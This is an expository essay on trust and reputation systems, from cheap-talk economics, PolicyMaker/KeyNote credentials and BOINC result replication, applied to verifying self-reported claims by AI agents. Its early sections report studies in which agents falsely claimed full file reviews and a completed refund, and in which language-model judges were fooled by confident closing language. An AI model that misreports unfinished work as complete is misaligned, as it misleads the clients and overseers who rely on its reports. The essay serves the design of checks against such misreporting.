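# Trust and reputation systems in distributed computing, and self-reported claims by AI agents

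## Self-reported claims and the ways to check them

Trust and reputation systems help participants in an open computer network decide whom to deal with and what to believe. Anyone can join such a network, and most participants know one another only through the messages they exchange. Since the 1990s, engineers have built these systems for access control, volunteer computing, online auctions, file sharing and telephone calls. The same problem now arises among AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, use other software and sometimes hand part of the work to someone else's agent.

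Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a summary of the termination clauses in forty supply contracts. It searches a public registry of the kind described in *ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard for listing agents on a blockchain. One entry leads to an Agent Card, the file in which an agent using the Agent2Agent protocol (Google's message format for agents) describes its own skills and address. This card lists the skill "summarise contract clauses", so the purchasing agent sends that agent the forty contracts. The agent returns a summary, which ends by saying that it has reviewed all forty contracts and completed the task.

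### Four claims in one exchange

The card names the company that runs the agent, which is a claim of identity, and lists a skill, which is a claim of ability. It may also state which model the agent runs on and whether its instructions let it keep client files, which are claims about configuration. The closing line reports a completed action. All four are self-reported claims, statements that a participant makes about itself, and each kind needs different evidence.

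An agent's identity is the easiest claim to check, but confirming it does little to verify the agent's other claims. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the agents on ERC-8004 registries, points out that the certificates used by secure websites authenticate domains, not conduct. Claims about ability need a test, preferably on material similar to contract clauses. Configuration is hard to check from outside because two quite different models can return nearly the same summary. Completed actions often leave a record, so researchers can compare what an agent reported with what it did.

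Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs closely resembling the contract job, including a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file, even though a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

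Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, also found false reports of success in simulated customer service. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database shows no such refund. These false reports made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. Advani wants evidence from more settings with independent checks before attributing the whole difference to them. That is fair, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

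### Why talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs the same to send whether it is true or false. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". An Agent Card fits this definition well enough, because adding a skill to it takes one line of text whether or not the agent has the skill.

A claim that takes no effort to make can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company, Rayco, that wants to give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. Rayco earns 1 if Sally has high ability and gets the demanding job, 3 if she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally also benefits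 only from a match, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask her about her ability.

Now change one number. Let a low-ability Sally get 2 from the demanding job, against 1 from the other, perhaps because it pays better and nobody can monitor the work. Both kinds of Sally will now say that their ability is high, so the sentence carries no information. Rayco is back to its 50-50 guess, on which the demanding job is worth 0.5 to it and the undemanding one 1.5. It offers everyone the undemanding job, and the able Sally loses out along with the company. (The market-wide version is the lemons problem, in which buyers who cannot tell good from bad will pay only for bad.)

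An agent whose operator collects a fee per task is in the same position as this second Sally, because the operator wants the work regardless of what the agent can do. If the operator has to bear the cost of botched summaries, the incentives move back toward the case in which Rayco could just ask.

Exaggeration lies in between. Suppose Sally's true ability is *t* and she wants Rayco to believe it is *t + b*. If Rayco discounts whatever she says by *c*, she can claim *t + b + c*, so precise figures become useless. Farrell and Rabin draw on a 1982 model by Crawford and Sobel to explain why vague claims can still be credible when precise ones are not. If Rayco recognises only a few broad grades, claiming the next grade up may get Sally a job she cannot handle, so she reports honestly. The larger *b* is, the coarser the grades must be. By this reasoning, "handles standard supply contracts" on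 a card might deserve some belief, unlike "97.3% accurate".

All this assumes that the speaker knows the truth and chooses what to say. Suppose the contract agent opened only thirty-one of the forty files. If it lost track and reported what it believed, it made an honest mistake. If it rounded "mostly finished" up to "finished", it exaggerated. It lied only if it knew about the other nine files and meant the manufacturer to believe it had opened them. These cases are hard to tell apart in language models, and some false reports fit none of them neatly. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to report their progress after losing their tools and their responsibility for the task. According to the paper, a model in that position may take "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do, even if the user's task is unfinished.

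Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim when the agent's own record contradicts it, and they infer nothing about intent. That is the right place for the manufacturer to start, since nine unread contracts do the same damage whether the agent lied or lost count. Intent matters more to whoever designs the remedy. The threat of a penalty may stop an agent from lying, but it does nothing directly for one that has lost count, whereas opening the log exposes both.

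### Signatures, attesters and labels

Many of these methods rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key, which is a long secret number, to compute a short string from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the string came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. A signature therefore proves who said something (strictly, which key signed it), but not that it is true. If the contract agent signs "all forty contracts reviewed" with nine still unread, the signature doesn't reveal the omission, but it lets the manufacturer show in a later dispute that the agent made the claim.

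The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a format for signed statements about people, organisations and things. Its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft of the standard that W3C adopted in May 2025, warns that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." Similarly, *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) states that signing an Agent Card protects it in transit but does not verify that its contents are true.

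An attested claim is one that a party or device other than the claimant, called the attester, has checked and signed. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming agents, gives this role to organisations called "trust roots", which vouch for an agent's existence and capabilities and publish the keys that let others verify their signatures. The attester can also be hardware, such as a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran. Such a statement is about the best evidence available for a claim about configuration, but *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, observes that knowing where an agent came from and how its makers built it cannot show why it acts as it does.

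The term "attestation" is used loosely. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking claims between agents, uses it for an agent's own structured assertion and calls the agent the attester. This blurs the distinction that readers of such messages most need, between an agent's own assertion and an attestation in the narrower sense, so it is better to keep the narrower sense.

A label is a short mark on a claim that shows whether an attester backs it. Message formats have begun to support something similar. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, has separate fields for an agent's capabilities, its trust level and its attestation evidence. The attestation field is recommended but not mandatory, so an agent's capabilities can still be listed without that evidence.

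### Four families of answer

Credentials are the oldest of the four. A credential is a signed statement of what the holder of a cryptographic key may do, or of what is true of that holder. Trust management is the practice of checking credentials against a local policy to decide whether to allow a request. *AgentDID* (2026), an identity scheme for agents, gives a sample credential in which an issuer certifies an agent's scores on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents. The agent scored 0.785 out of 1 overall, with 0.75 for web shopping and 0.68 for operating a computer. An agent cannot forge a signature from someone else's key, which makes credentials a real advance on the Agent Card. But no score in the sample concerns contracts. Hu and Rong add that issuers can be careless or compromised, and that a credential can remain valid after the good behaviour that earned it has stopped.

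Another approach is to check the work rather than the claimant. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four ways to do so: inspect the result directly, pay an outside auditor, demand a cryptographic proof that a given program ran correctly, or have several agents judge the result and reward those who side with the majority. An older method, similar to the last, sends the same computation to several machines and compares their answers. These methods suit code with a good set of tests, but not open-ended research. Using another language model as the checker can also be unreliable. Advani tested five models as judges of customer-service transcripts. No set-up scored above 0.65 at telling false success from real success, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the judges took confident closing language as a sign of completion. A simple classifier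 based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

When nobody can easily check the work, people ask others about a participant's past conduct. A reputation system collects these reports, combines them and makes the result available to later partners. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd describe the usual form, in which the parties rate each other after a transaction and the combined ratings help others decide whether to deal with them. This also gives everyone a reason to behave well. A third party that reports its own experience of a participant is called a witness. Jøsang argues in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that referrals should rest only on first-hand experience, since otherwise opinions circulate back to their sources and look like new evidence.

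The remaining family of methods focuses on the reporters and their incentives. The statistical version compares a witness's past reports with outcomes and gives less weight to witnesses who were often wrong. The economic version uses money to encourage honesty, either by paying for accurate reports or by taking a deposit. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues sketch, the agent doing the work deposits a stake before it starts. The task counts as successful unless the client objects within a set period and posts a matching bond. If the two cannot settle the dispute automatically, a panel decides what happens to the money. This can move a second Sally toward honesty, but it requires somebody to be able to establish fault, so it depends on the other families more than it may seem to.

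Hu and Rong list one more option, constraint, which means confining an agent so that it can do little harm even if its claims are false. They conclude that no single mechanism is enough.

### Trust, reputation and false identities

Trust is one party's private judgement, while reputation is a shared record that others can consult. Jøsang illustrates the difference with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation," in which the speaker knows something that the record lacks. Conversely, a contract agent with an excellent record may still fall short of what the manufacturer requires before letting it work on a merger agreement.

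Participants can also manipulate a shared record by creating or dropping identities. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities and uses them to gain influence, for instance by submitting many favorable reports about itself. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* to describe a threat to repeated computation. If a client sends a job to what appear to be three machines and compares the results, the comparison is useless if one machine is using all three names. Douceur also proved that the attack is always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions. In whitewashing, a participant drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Both attacks are easy wherever an identity is just a key, because a computer can keep generating new keys. Some designs respond by trusting certain participants, called pre-trusted peers, from the outset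 and deriving trust in everyone else from them.

### What a label would have to do

Reputation systems need lasting identities, a steady supply of reports, and some defence against people who game them, whereas a claimed-or-attested label is one word beside a claim. For the label to replace a reputation system, a stranger who saw only the label would, at a minimum, have to turn away roughly the same bad partners as a stranger who saw the whole record. Four tests help to judge whether any system comes close to that standard.

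One question is who checks the claim. If the contract agent's own operator issues the mark, it is still a self-reported claim. If an outside attester issues it, the buyer needs some reason to believe the attester, and that reason may be the attester's reputation.

Readers also need to know what the check covers. "Attested" on an Agent Card might refer only to the company's name, but a hurried reader could think it covers the skill.

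How far to rely on a claim without a label depends partly on how common labels are, because a missing label is a warning only where honest participants can easily get one. It also depends on the stakes. Jøsang imagines people who refuse to climb down a frayed rope in a fire drill but would use the same rope in a real fire, even though their opinion of the rope hasn't changed. Hu and Rong would let agents rely on bare claims and available credentials for public queries and rough drafts, but would demand stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. A manufacturer might accept an unlabelled summary as background reading but refuse to drop a supplier because of it.

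The last difference between a reputation system and a label is what happens after a failure. Suppose the manufacturer discovers the nine unread contracts. In a reputation system, it files a report that the next customer can see. With a label alone, the next customer finds the same card in the registry, still marked "attested", unless the attester hears of the failure and withdraws the mark.

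## PolicyMaker and KeyNote, which check credentials instead of identities

By the mid-1990s, the two well-known ways to certify a public key were PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting and signing email, and X.509, an international standard for certificates. In both, a certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a certain name. In 1996 three researchers at AT&T, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, objected in *Decentralized Trust Management* that such a certificate doesn't show what the key is allowed to do. A purchasing department that receives a signed order for $3,000 of steel needs to know whether that key may place the order. The holder's name helps only if the department also keeps a table of who may order what, and an error in that table can do as much damage as an error in a certificate.

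"Decentralized Trust Management" lists seven steps for handling a signed request with certificates. The application checks the signatures, checks that the certificates haven't been revoked, finds a path from a certifier it trusts, extracts the names, looks them up in its own database, decides whether the action is allowed, and goes ahead. Certificates didn't help with that decision, so every programmer had to write that part again. The paper proposes four steps instead: check the signatures, check for revocation, submit everything to a "trust management engine" along with the local policy, and go ahead if the engine approves. PolicyMaker was a prototype of such an engine.

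Leaving out names also helps when they should stay secret. An electronic voting system must verify that a person is registered to vote, but perhaps should not identify that person.

### How PolicyMaker answers a query

Suppose an email program receives a signed message whose headers list the sender as Alice and the organisation as Bob Labs. Anyone can type those headers, so at this point they are self-reported claims of identity. The program uses other software to check the signature and identify the key that made it. It then writes an action string, a short text describing what the keyholder wants to do, in this case to send mail as Alice of Bob Labs.

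PolicyMaker checks that string against the recipient's local policy and against credentials. The recipient writes the policy, which needs no signature because it never leaves the recipient's machine. In this example, the policy accepts the key of Bob, the company's president, for any message with "Bob Labs" in the organisation line. Credentials come from other people and must be signed. Bob has signed one that accepts Alice's key for messages with "Alice" in the sender line.

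Each statement contains a filter, a small program that accepts or rejects action strings. PolicyMaker looks for a chain of statements that starts at the local policy and ends at the key that signed the message, and the action string has to pass every filter along it. Alice's message passes both, so the answer is yes. If she gives her organisation as Matt Labs, the message fails the recipient's own filter. If she signs as John, it fails Bob's. (Filters can also add conditions to the answer, so the engine can return "yes, provided that" as well as yes or no.)

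Another of the paper's examples does without names altogether. A key may sign purchase orders of up to $500 by itself, or up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent holds the "buyer" key, a manager holds another, and the finance department issues the credentials. In a simplified version of PolicyMaker's notation, the rules could look like this:

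```
POLICY   ASSERTS  finance            WHERE  the order is from this company
finance  ASSERTS  buyer              WHERE  amount <= $500
finance  ASSERTS  buyer and manager  WHERE  amount <= $5,000
```

Four orders then come out as follows.

| Signed by | Amount | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| buyer | $400 | yes | passes the policy's filter and the $500 filter |
| buyer | $3,000 | no | too large for one key, and the other credential needs two |
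| buyer and manager | $3,000 | yes | passes the policy's filter and the $5,000 filter |
| buyer and manager | $6,000 | no | no credential covers this amount |

The same notation can handle "any three directors, up to $1,000,000", and the paper works through an $800,000 order of that kind.

The PolicyMaker engine does not interpret the action strings it receives. The application writes them, and if it writes "$400" for an order that is really for $4,000, the engine will approve it as a $400 order. Blaze and colleagues left it to each application to describe its actions accurately, and they warned that a carelessly written policy could have unexpected results.

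### Who decides whom to trust

In PGP, any user can act as an "introducer" by signing another user's key. Users rate their introducers as unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted or completely trusted, and choose how much support a key needs. A cautious user might require signatures from two completely trusted introducers, while a less cautious one might accept signatures from one completely trusted introducer or two marginally trusted ones. The resulting network became known as the web of trust, although a signature doesn't vouch for the key owner's honesty. If Ann signs Ben's key, she vouches only that the key is his. And if Ann completely trusts Ben as an introducer, and Ben completely trusts Carla, that doesn't determine how far Ann should trust Carla.

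X.509 relied instead on official certification authorities arranged in a tree. Two strangers could check each other's keys if their authorities had a common ancestor. Blaze and colleagues thought PGP's informal introductions too unreliable for commerce, but they also objected to a single global tree, because it could force competing companies to depend on authorities they had no good reason to trust.

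PolicyMaker leaves the choice to whoever receives the request. A company can accept certificates from two authorities for small transactions and require one from a third, more reliable authority for large transactions. It can also defer part of the decision to someone else, as the email recipient did with Bob, and that person may defer to others in turn. Trust can therefore pass along a chain, but the recipient's policy limits which actions it covers and how many times it can be passed on.

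Now suppose the purchasing agent signs itself a credential authorizing orders of up to $50,000. The signature is genuine, but a chain can reach this credential only through the one that finance issued to the buyer key, whose filter allows at most $500, so the new credential gives the agent no additional authority. A keyholder can pass on all or part of the authority it has received but cannot enlarge it.

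The manufacturer would also disregard the contract agent's skill line, "summarise contract clauses", unless its policy trusts, directly or through others, someone who vouches for that skill, such as a testing firm. The manufacturer could accept an agent's word on something harmless, like the file formats it prefers, but it would have to write that into its policy.

Even a complete chain of credentials shows only that the signer has permission. The manufacturer may well have authorised the contract agent's key to sign completion reports. PolicyMaker would then approve the agent's report on all forty contracts, even though the agent had not read nine of them.

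### Why bad conduct leaves no trace

Trust in PolicyMaker is monotonic, meaning that a new policy statement or credential can add permission but never take it away. More exactly, if an assertion approves an action given some set of evidence, it also approves that action given any larger set that contains the first (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *The Role of Trust Management in Distributed Systems Security*, 1999).

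If filters can be arbitrary programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the credentials prove that a request complies with the policy. Even some natural restricted versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The version PolicyMaker used can be solved in a reasonable time, but the answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the assertions are monotonic.

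Monotonic rules also have a security advantage. The requester often supplies the credentials, and a requester with a bad record has reason to leave out the bad parts. Under a monotonic rule, hiding a document never helps the requester, and the recipient never allows a dangerous action merely because it failed to find an objection.

The drawback is that the engine cannot hold an agent's past behavior against it. If the purchasing agent has signed ten orders of $450 each for parts that nobody needed, the engine will still approve the eleventh. An auditor could sign a complaint and the manufacturer could add it to the evidence, but by definition added evidence cannot turn an approval into a refusal. A reputation system needs evidence to have that effect, because a bad report must be able to lower someone's standing.

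The rule also excludes revocation lists, which name credentials that are no longer valid. The 1999 paper offers an alternative in which the recipient demands a "certificate of non-revocation" instead of checking that a key is absent from the list. The 1996 design had already allowed for a revocation service that keeps issuing such statements, with more recent ones required for high-value transactions. When the service stops issuing them, the permission lapses.

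The same method could work for conduct. Finance might issue a weekly certificate of good standing only to buyers whose recent orders had held up. But somebody in finance would have to collect and weigh the complaints, so the company would still be running a reputation system, and PolicyMaker would only check its output. A later engine, REFEREE, did allow non-monotonic policies. In 1999, Blaze and colleagues were unsure whether the extra power justified a more complicated system that nobody had yet analysed as thoroughly.

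KeyNote, PolicyMaker's successor, kept the monotonic rule and mostly made the idea easier to use. It checks signatures itself, whereas PolicyMaker left that to the application. It also requires everyone to write policies and credentials in one small language, which has no loops, so a stranger's credential cannot tie up the recipient's computer. A KeyNote credential looks rather like an email header, with lines for the key that grants the authority, the keys that receive it, the conditions and the signature. KeyNote's output is only advice, which an application can ignore.

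### When the issuer is wrong

*Distributed Trust* (Ioannidis and Keromytis, 2004) describes a case in which VeriSign, a commercial certification authority, mistakenly issued an X.509 certificate in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to an unknown person. The signature was VeriSign's, so a recipient who trusted VeriSign would have found a valid chain. The remedy was revocation, which works only after someone has noticed the mistake, and only for recipients who check whether a certificate has been revoked.

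PolicyMaker would not have caught this either. If the recipient's policy accepts an issuer's key, PolicyMaker also accepts credentials the issuer signs by mistake. But the policy can limit what the key is accepted for. The email recipient accepts Bob's key only for Bob Labs, so if Bob certifies an impostor, the impostor can pass only as someone at Bob Labs. If recipients trust an authority to certify any company, the same mistake could let an impostor pass as someone at any company.

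Somebody still has to judge the issuer of a credential. Blaze and colleagues argued in 1999 that a signature on software is only as good as the verifier's ability to assess the signer, which may depend on personal knowledge, technical competence or social factors that people understand badly. With a credential, the verifier has to decide whether to believe the issuer instead of a stranger. That is often much easier, because there are fewer issuers and they last longer.

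### Credentials for AI agents

Thirty years later, engineers are having much the same argument about AI agents. After a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. She added that an agent can show that it has authority without revealing who granted it, as in the voting example.

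The proposed login extension *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* comes closest to PolicyMaker in how it handles delegation. A login server signs a token, a short-lived credential that must name the agent's model, its provider and whoever most recently delegated authority to it. The token may also list every step of delegation, starting with the original user. A recipient of this list must check that it trusts the issuer of each step, that whoever received authority at one step passed it on at the next, and that nobody granted more authority than they held. If the list passes, the recipient knows that issuers it trusts have recorded an unbroken line of permission from a user to this agent, but not whether the agent does its job well.

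The token's description of the agent is less well supported. Whoever sets up the agent registers its provider, supported models and capabilities with the server. The server can therefore sign a model name that is only a self-reported claim, and the signature proves only that the server issued the statement. Attestation evidence could help verify some claims. The recipient would check the evidence's signature and date, and compare measurements of the machine with known good values. But the proposal doesn't require this evidence, although it does require the model's name.

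The token's trust-level field is optional. The proposal specifies formats for delegation, capabilities and attestation, but its format rules include no scale for trust. Two servers could both write "high" and mean different things, so the field alone proves only that a server chose that word.

Agent Name Service (ANS) verifies the identity of AI agents. The Linux Foundation took on the project in November 2026, with support from eleven organisations. Rudra's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (2026) explains that an operator proves it controls an internet domain and then receives certificates for an agent under that domain, and the registration goes into a public log. Anyone who hears from the agent can confirm that the registration exists and has not been revoked, and that the agent holds the matching key. Applications decide what the agent may do, according to the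 project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala et al., 2026), a draft specification submitted to the IETF but with no formal standing there, starts with the example of a payment agent instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor could register a look-alike domain and get a valid website certificate for it, because the most common kind of certificate shows only that someone controls the domain. The impostor could also register with ANS, since the minimum registration tests only for control of the domain. ANS allows stronger evidence, such as a certificate that verifies the organisation or a standard company identifier, but doesn't require it. Without such evidence, the payment agent is safe only if it already knows the supplier's real domain.

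Another concern is a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly replaces its model. ANS requires a new version number and registration for every change to the software. But the log proves only which version the operator declared and when, so it doesn't change if an operator swaps the model without declaring it. The draft leaves hardware attestation of the running program to future work.

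The draft also has three grades of verification. At Bronze, the client checks the agent's website certificate. Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint of that certificate in the domain's public records, and Gold adds a check of the log. The grade describes the checks the client ran rather than rating the agent, so two clients can give the same agent different grades.

Courtney and colleagues assign conduct to a separate layer of reputation scores, which other services would compute from transaction records and disputes. Audits and similar documents have their own layer, and an operator can list them on an optional "Trust Card". The sample card, for a customer-support agent, has two entries, an outside auditor's report on the company's internal controls and a list of the agent's software components with "self" in its issuer field. The issuer field distinguishes attested claims from self-reported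 ones, so a recipient could write a policy that accepts the auditor's entry and ignores the other. If the contract agent had the same card, the manufacturer still could not learn from it whether the agent opens all forty files.

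## BOINC, which grants credit only after comparing results

A credential can show that someone is allowed to do a job, but not that they did it properly. Scientists who ran volunteer computing projects had to work out whether strangers had done their jobs properly. In volunteer computing, people lend researchers spare time on their home computers. A program on the volunteer's machine fetches a job from the project's server, runs it and sends back the result.

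The best-known project, SETI@home, searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. It launched in May 1999 and had about a million active participants at its peak. David Anderson, the computer scientist who coordinated it, then wrote BOINC (the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing) so other scientists could run their own projects. About fifty projects have used it, as Anderson recounts in *A brief history of BOINC* (2022).

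Each machine reported its results and how much work it had done. The amount of work mattered a great deal to the volunteers, who earned no money but received credit, a score for the computing they contributed. Public leaderboards ranked people and teams by credit. According to *SETI@home* (2025), a technical account of the project, some volunteers bought powerful computers just to run SETI@home.

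### How volunteers cheated

Some volunteers sent back false results to climb the rankings. Biersdorfer (2001) reported in the New York Times article *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* that under 1% of jobs showed signs of tampering. Yet Anderson estimated that in some months half of the project's resources had gone into catching cheats. He could easily cancel a cheat's account, but the cheat could open another, which is the simplest form of whitewashing. In a later statement on the project's forum, reported in Neowin's *SETI@home to investigate "cheating"*, Anderson acknowledged a recent rise in cheating and promised that BOINC would be "cheat resistant".

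In *BOINC*, a 2004 conference paper, Anderson attributes most bad results to malfunctioning machines and only some to malicious people. Volunteers often overclocked their processors, running them faster than the rated speed, and the hot chips made errors.

Volunteers also argued over what counted as cheating. BOINC's software measured each machine's speed, and some people installed modified versions that reported higher speeds. In *@Admins* (2005), a thread on the Rosetta@home forum, one volunteer asked the staff to send every job to three machines because many users were inflating their credit this way. Another replied that using a modified version was not cheating.

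### Checking a result by repeating it

BOINC's main defence was replication, running the same job on more than one machine. The server sends copies to machines with different owners and waits for a quorum, the number of results the project requires before comparing them. If enough results agree, the server accepts one as the official result. Otherwise it sends out more copies, one at a time, up to a limit. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) gives the principle behind this, which is that everything except the project's own servers is unreliable, perhaps maliciously so.

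Two machines that run the same job correctly may still return slightly different results, because different processors round numbers differently. SETI@home therefore treated two frequencies as equal if they were within 0.1 Hz of each other, and two power readings as equal if they differed by at most 1%.

Some jobs nearly always have the same answer. If a project tests large numbers to see whether they are prime, a cheat can return "not prime" every time without doing any work and will usually match the honest machines. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), a later and fuller description of the platform, recommends that such programs also return some intermediate figures, which a machine can get only by doing the calculation. A manufacturer that asks several agents whether a contract contains anything unusual has the same problem, because an agent that answers "nothing unusual" without reading the contract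 will often be right.

Biersdorfer describes another check, which two Stanford doctoral students, Golle and Mironov, proposed. The project plants items with known answers, called ringers, in the data. If a machine's results don't include the ringers, it did not process the data. Anderson cautioned that ringers can show that a machine did all its work, but not that its answer is correct.

### Claimed and granted credit

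The early credit rule applied the same comparison to the amount of work. Its unit, the Cobblestone, was one hundredth of a day's work on a reference computer. BOINC's *Computation credit*, a page of early documentation, defines that computer by its scores on two standard speed tests: 1,000 on Whetstone, which measures arithmetic with decimals, and 1,000 on Dhrystone, which measures other operations. In *How is claimed credit determined?*, a forum thread that a volunteer named Bruce Wilson started, another volunteer gave the formula:

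```
claimed credit = (Whetstone + Dhrystone) × processor seconds / 1,728,000
```

The reference computer, running for a full day (86,400 seconds), would therefore claim 100. Everything on the right-hand side came from the volunteer's own machine, so this "claimed credit" was self-reported, and a volunteer could raise it at will by running a modified program.

The server then set the "granted credit", which counted towards the rankings. Each project could choose its own rule for this. The 2004 paper mentions taking the average or the minimum of the claims that came with correct results. If three or more results were valid, Einstein@Home, which searches for gravitational waves and pulsars, dropped the highest and lowest claims and averaged the rest. If only two were valid, it granted the lower claim.

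Suppose three machines return valid results and claim credits of 53.50, 61.65 and 70.85. The server drops the lowest and highest claims, and all three machines receive 61.65. If the owner of the third machine had claimed 700, they would still have received 61.65. But the rule works only when most of the claims in a group are honest. If two owners had inflated their claims to 600 and 700, all three machines would have received 600.

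Those three figures come from a real job. A volunteer, tokie, in *Low credit*, posted its record in September 2005 to ask why the credit was so low:

| Order of arrival | Processor seconds | Claimed | Result | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43,264 | 61.65 | valid | 53.50 |
| Second | 30,261 | 89.95 | invalid | 0 |
| Third | 47,741 | 53.50 | valid | 53.50 |
| Fourth | 23,290 | 70.85 | valid | 53.50 |

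The server compared the results as soon as it had three. One was wrong and earned nothing, although it had the highest claim. The credit for the other two was set at the lower of their claims, 53.50. The fourth machine reported about ten hours later and received the same amount. Einstein@Home's director confirmed in the thread that the rule had worked as intended.

BOINC's distinction between claimed and granted credit is an early version of the claimed-or-attested label. Volunteers had little reason to ask who vouched for the granted figure, because the project that issued it had also set the job and compared the results.

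### What replaced the rule

Honest machines also made very different claims. By the formula, the fourth machine in the table had speed scores about 2.7 times those of the third, but it finished the job only about twice as fast, so it claimed a third more credit for the same work. Wilson had noticed machines claiming 50 and 100 for the same job. In *Credit*, FluffyChicken (2006) passed on to other volunteers the notes from a 2006 BOINC workshop, which list reducing this variation among the goals. According to a forum post, *Other way of credit counting*, SETI@home was by then moving to a count of the arithmetic operations in each job.

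Graphics processors made the speed tests even less useful, because programs typically reach only a small and variable fraction of the chip's theoretical speed. By the time of Anderson's 2019 paper, projects whose jobs were all alike could grant a fixed amount of credit per job. If a program repeated one calculation an unpredictable number of times, the project could grant credit per repetition.

For everything else, the server multiplied the running time by the theoretical peak speed of the processors used. It then adjusted for how efficient that version of the program usually was, and for how the machine's past figures compared with other machines'. Finally, it averaged the results across the copies of the job, giving outliers less weight. A machine that always reported triple the normal running time should therefore gain little once the server had a history for it.

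Volunteers still supplied the running time themselves, and a newly registered machine had no history. Some jobs also have no normal running time. In *CreditNew based on CPU time* (2021), a discussion on a BOINC mailing list, one participant described jobs that could take a minute or several hours depending on random choices made during the run. Repeating such a job on a second computer gave a completely different time, so comparing times could not expose an exaggeration.

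### Adaptive replication

Running every job twice wastes half of the available computing power. To reduce this waste, BOINC introduced adaptive replication, in which the server counts how many results in a row from each machine have passed the comparison. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the server treats the machine as trusted and repeats only some of its jobs, chosen at random. The share of jobs repeated falls towards zero as the count rises. In SETI@home's version, a machine that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had again returned a number of valid results.

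With full replication, 1,000 jobs take at least 2,000 runs. If the server repeats only 3% of the jobs, they take about 1,030 runs. SETI@home reduced the share of its computing power used for repeat runs from 50% to a few percent.

Anderson calls this record a "reputation", though it is a very limited one. The server relies only on comparisons it has made itself, so false reports from others can't affect the record. It keeps a separate count for each version of a program on each machine, since a computer may be reliable when it uses its main processor and unreliable when it uses its graphics chip. Whitewashing brings little benefit, because the server initially compares every result from a new identity.

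A dishonest volunteer could still build up a good record and then start sending false results. If the server checks 5% of that machine's jobs, the chance that it checks at least one of twenty false results is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. By the time it catches one, other false results may already be in the project's database. Anderson maintains that the error rate can stay low even with malicious volunteers, but it does not fall to zero.

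Adaptive replication also changes what granted credit means. Under the old rule, it meant that the server had compared the result with another. Now it may mean only that the result came from a machine whose earlier results had matched, though the label looks the same in both cases.

### When comparison works

Comparing results works only if the results are comparable, their errors are independent, and the tasks are easy to repeat. Volunteer computing came close to meeting all three conditions, though this took some effort.

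In many physical simulations, tiny rounding differences grow until two correct runs give very different results. BOINC can deal with this by sending all copies of a job to machines with the same kind of processor and operating system, which should produce identical output. This makes the copies less independent. If the version of the program for that kind of machine has a bug, every copy may contain the same error, and the server will accept it.

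Colluding machines also don't err independently. Suppose one party controls 1% of a project's machines and has them all return the same false answer to a given job. The server picks machines at random and accepts the first two results that match. If one of the party's machines gets the first copy, the false answer is accepted when the party also controls the second machine or, if the first two results differ, the third. The chance of this is about 2%, and it rises to 51% if the party controls 30% of the machines. BOINC sends each user at most one copy of a job, which stops an account from confirming its own result but doesn't stop one party from using many accounts (a Sybil attack).

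Anderson suggested in 2019 that trusted execution environments might make comparison unnecessary, because they prevent a machine's owner from tampering with the programs that run inside them. This would stop volunteers from cheating, but it would not remove bugs in the programs.

### Agents that share a model

A manufacturer could try the same method on its forty supply contracts by giving them to three agents and comparing the answers. Summaries in free prose will never match word for word, so the manufacturer would have to ask questions with definite answers, such as what notice period each contract requires. Repeating the work also costs more than it does in BOINC, since these agents charge for it.

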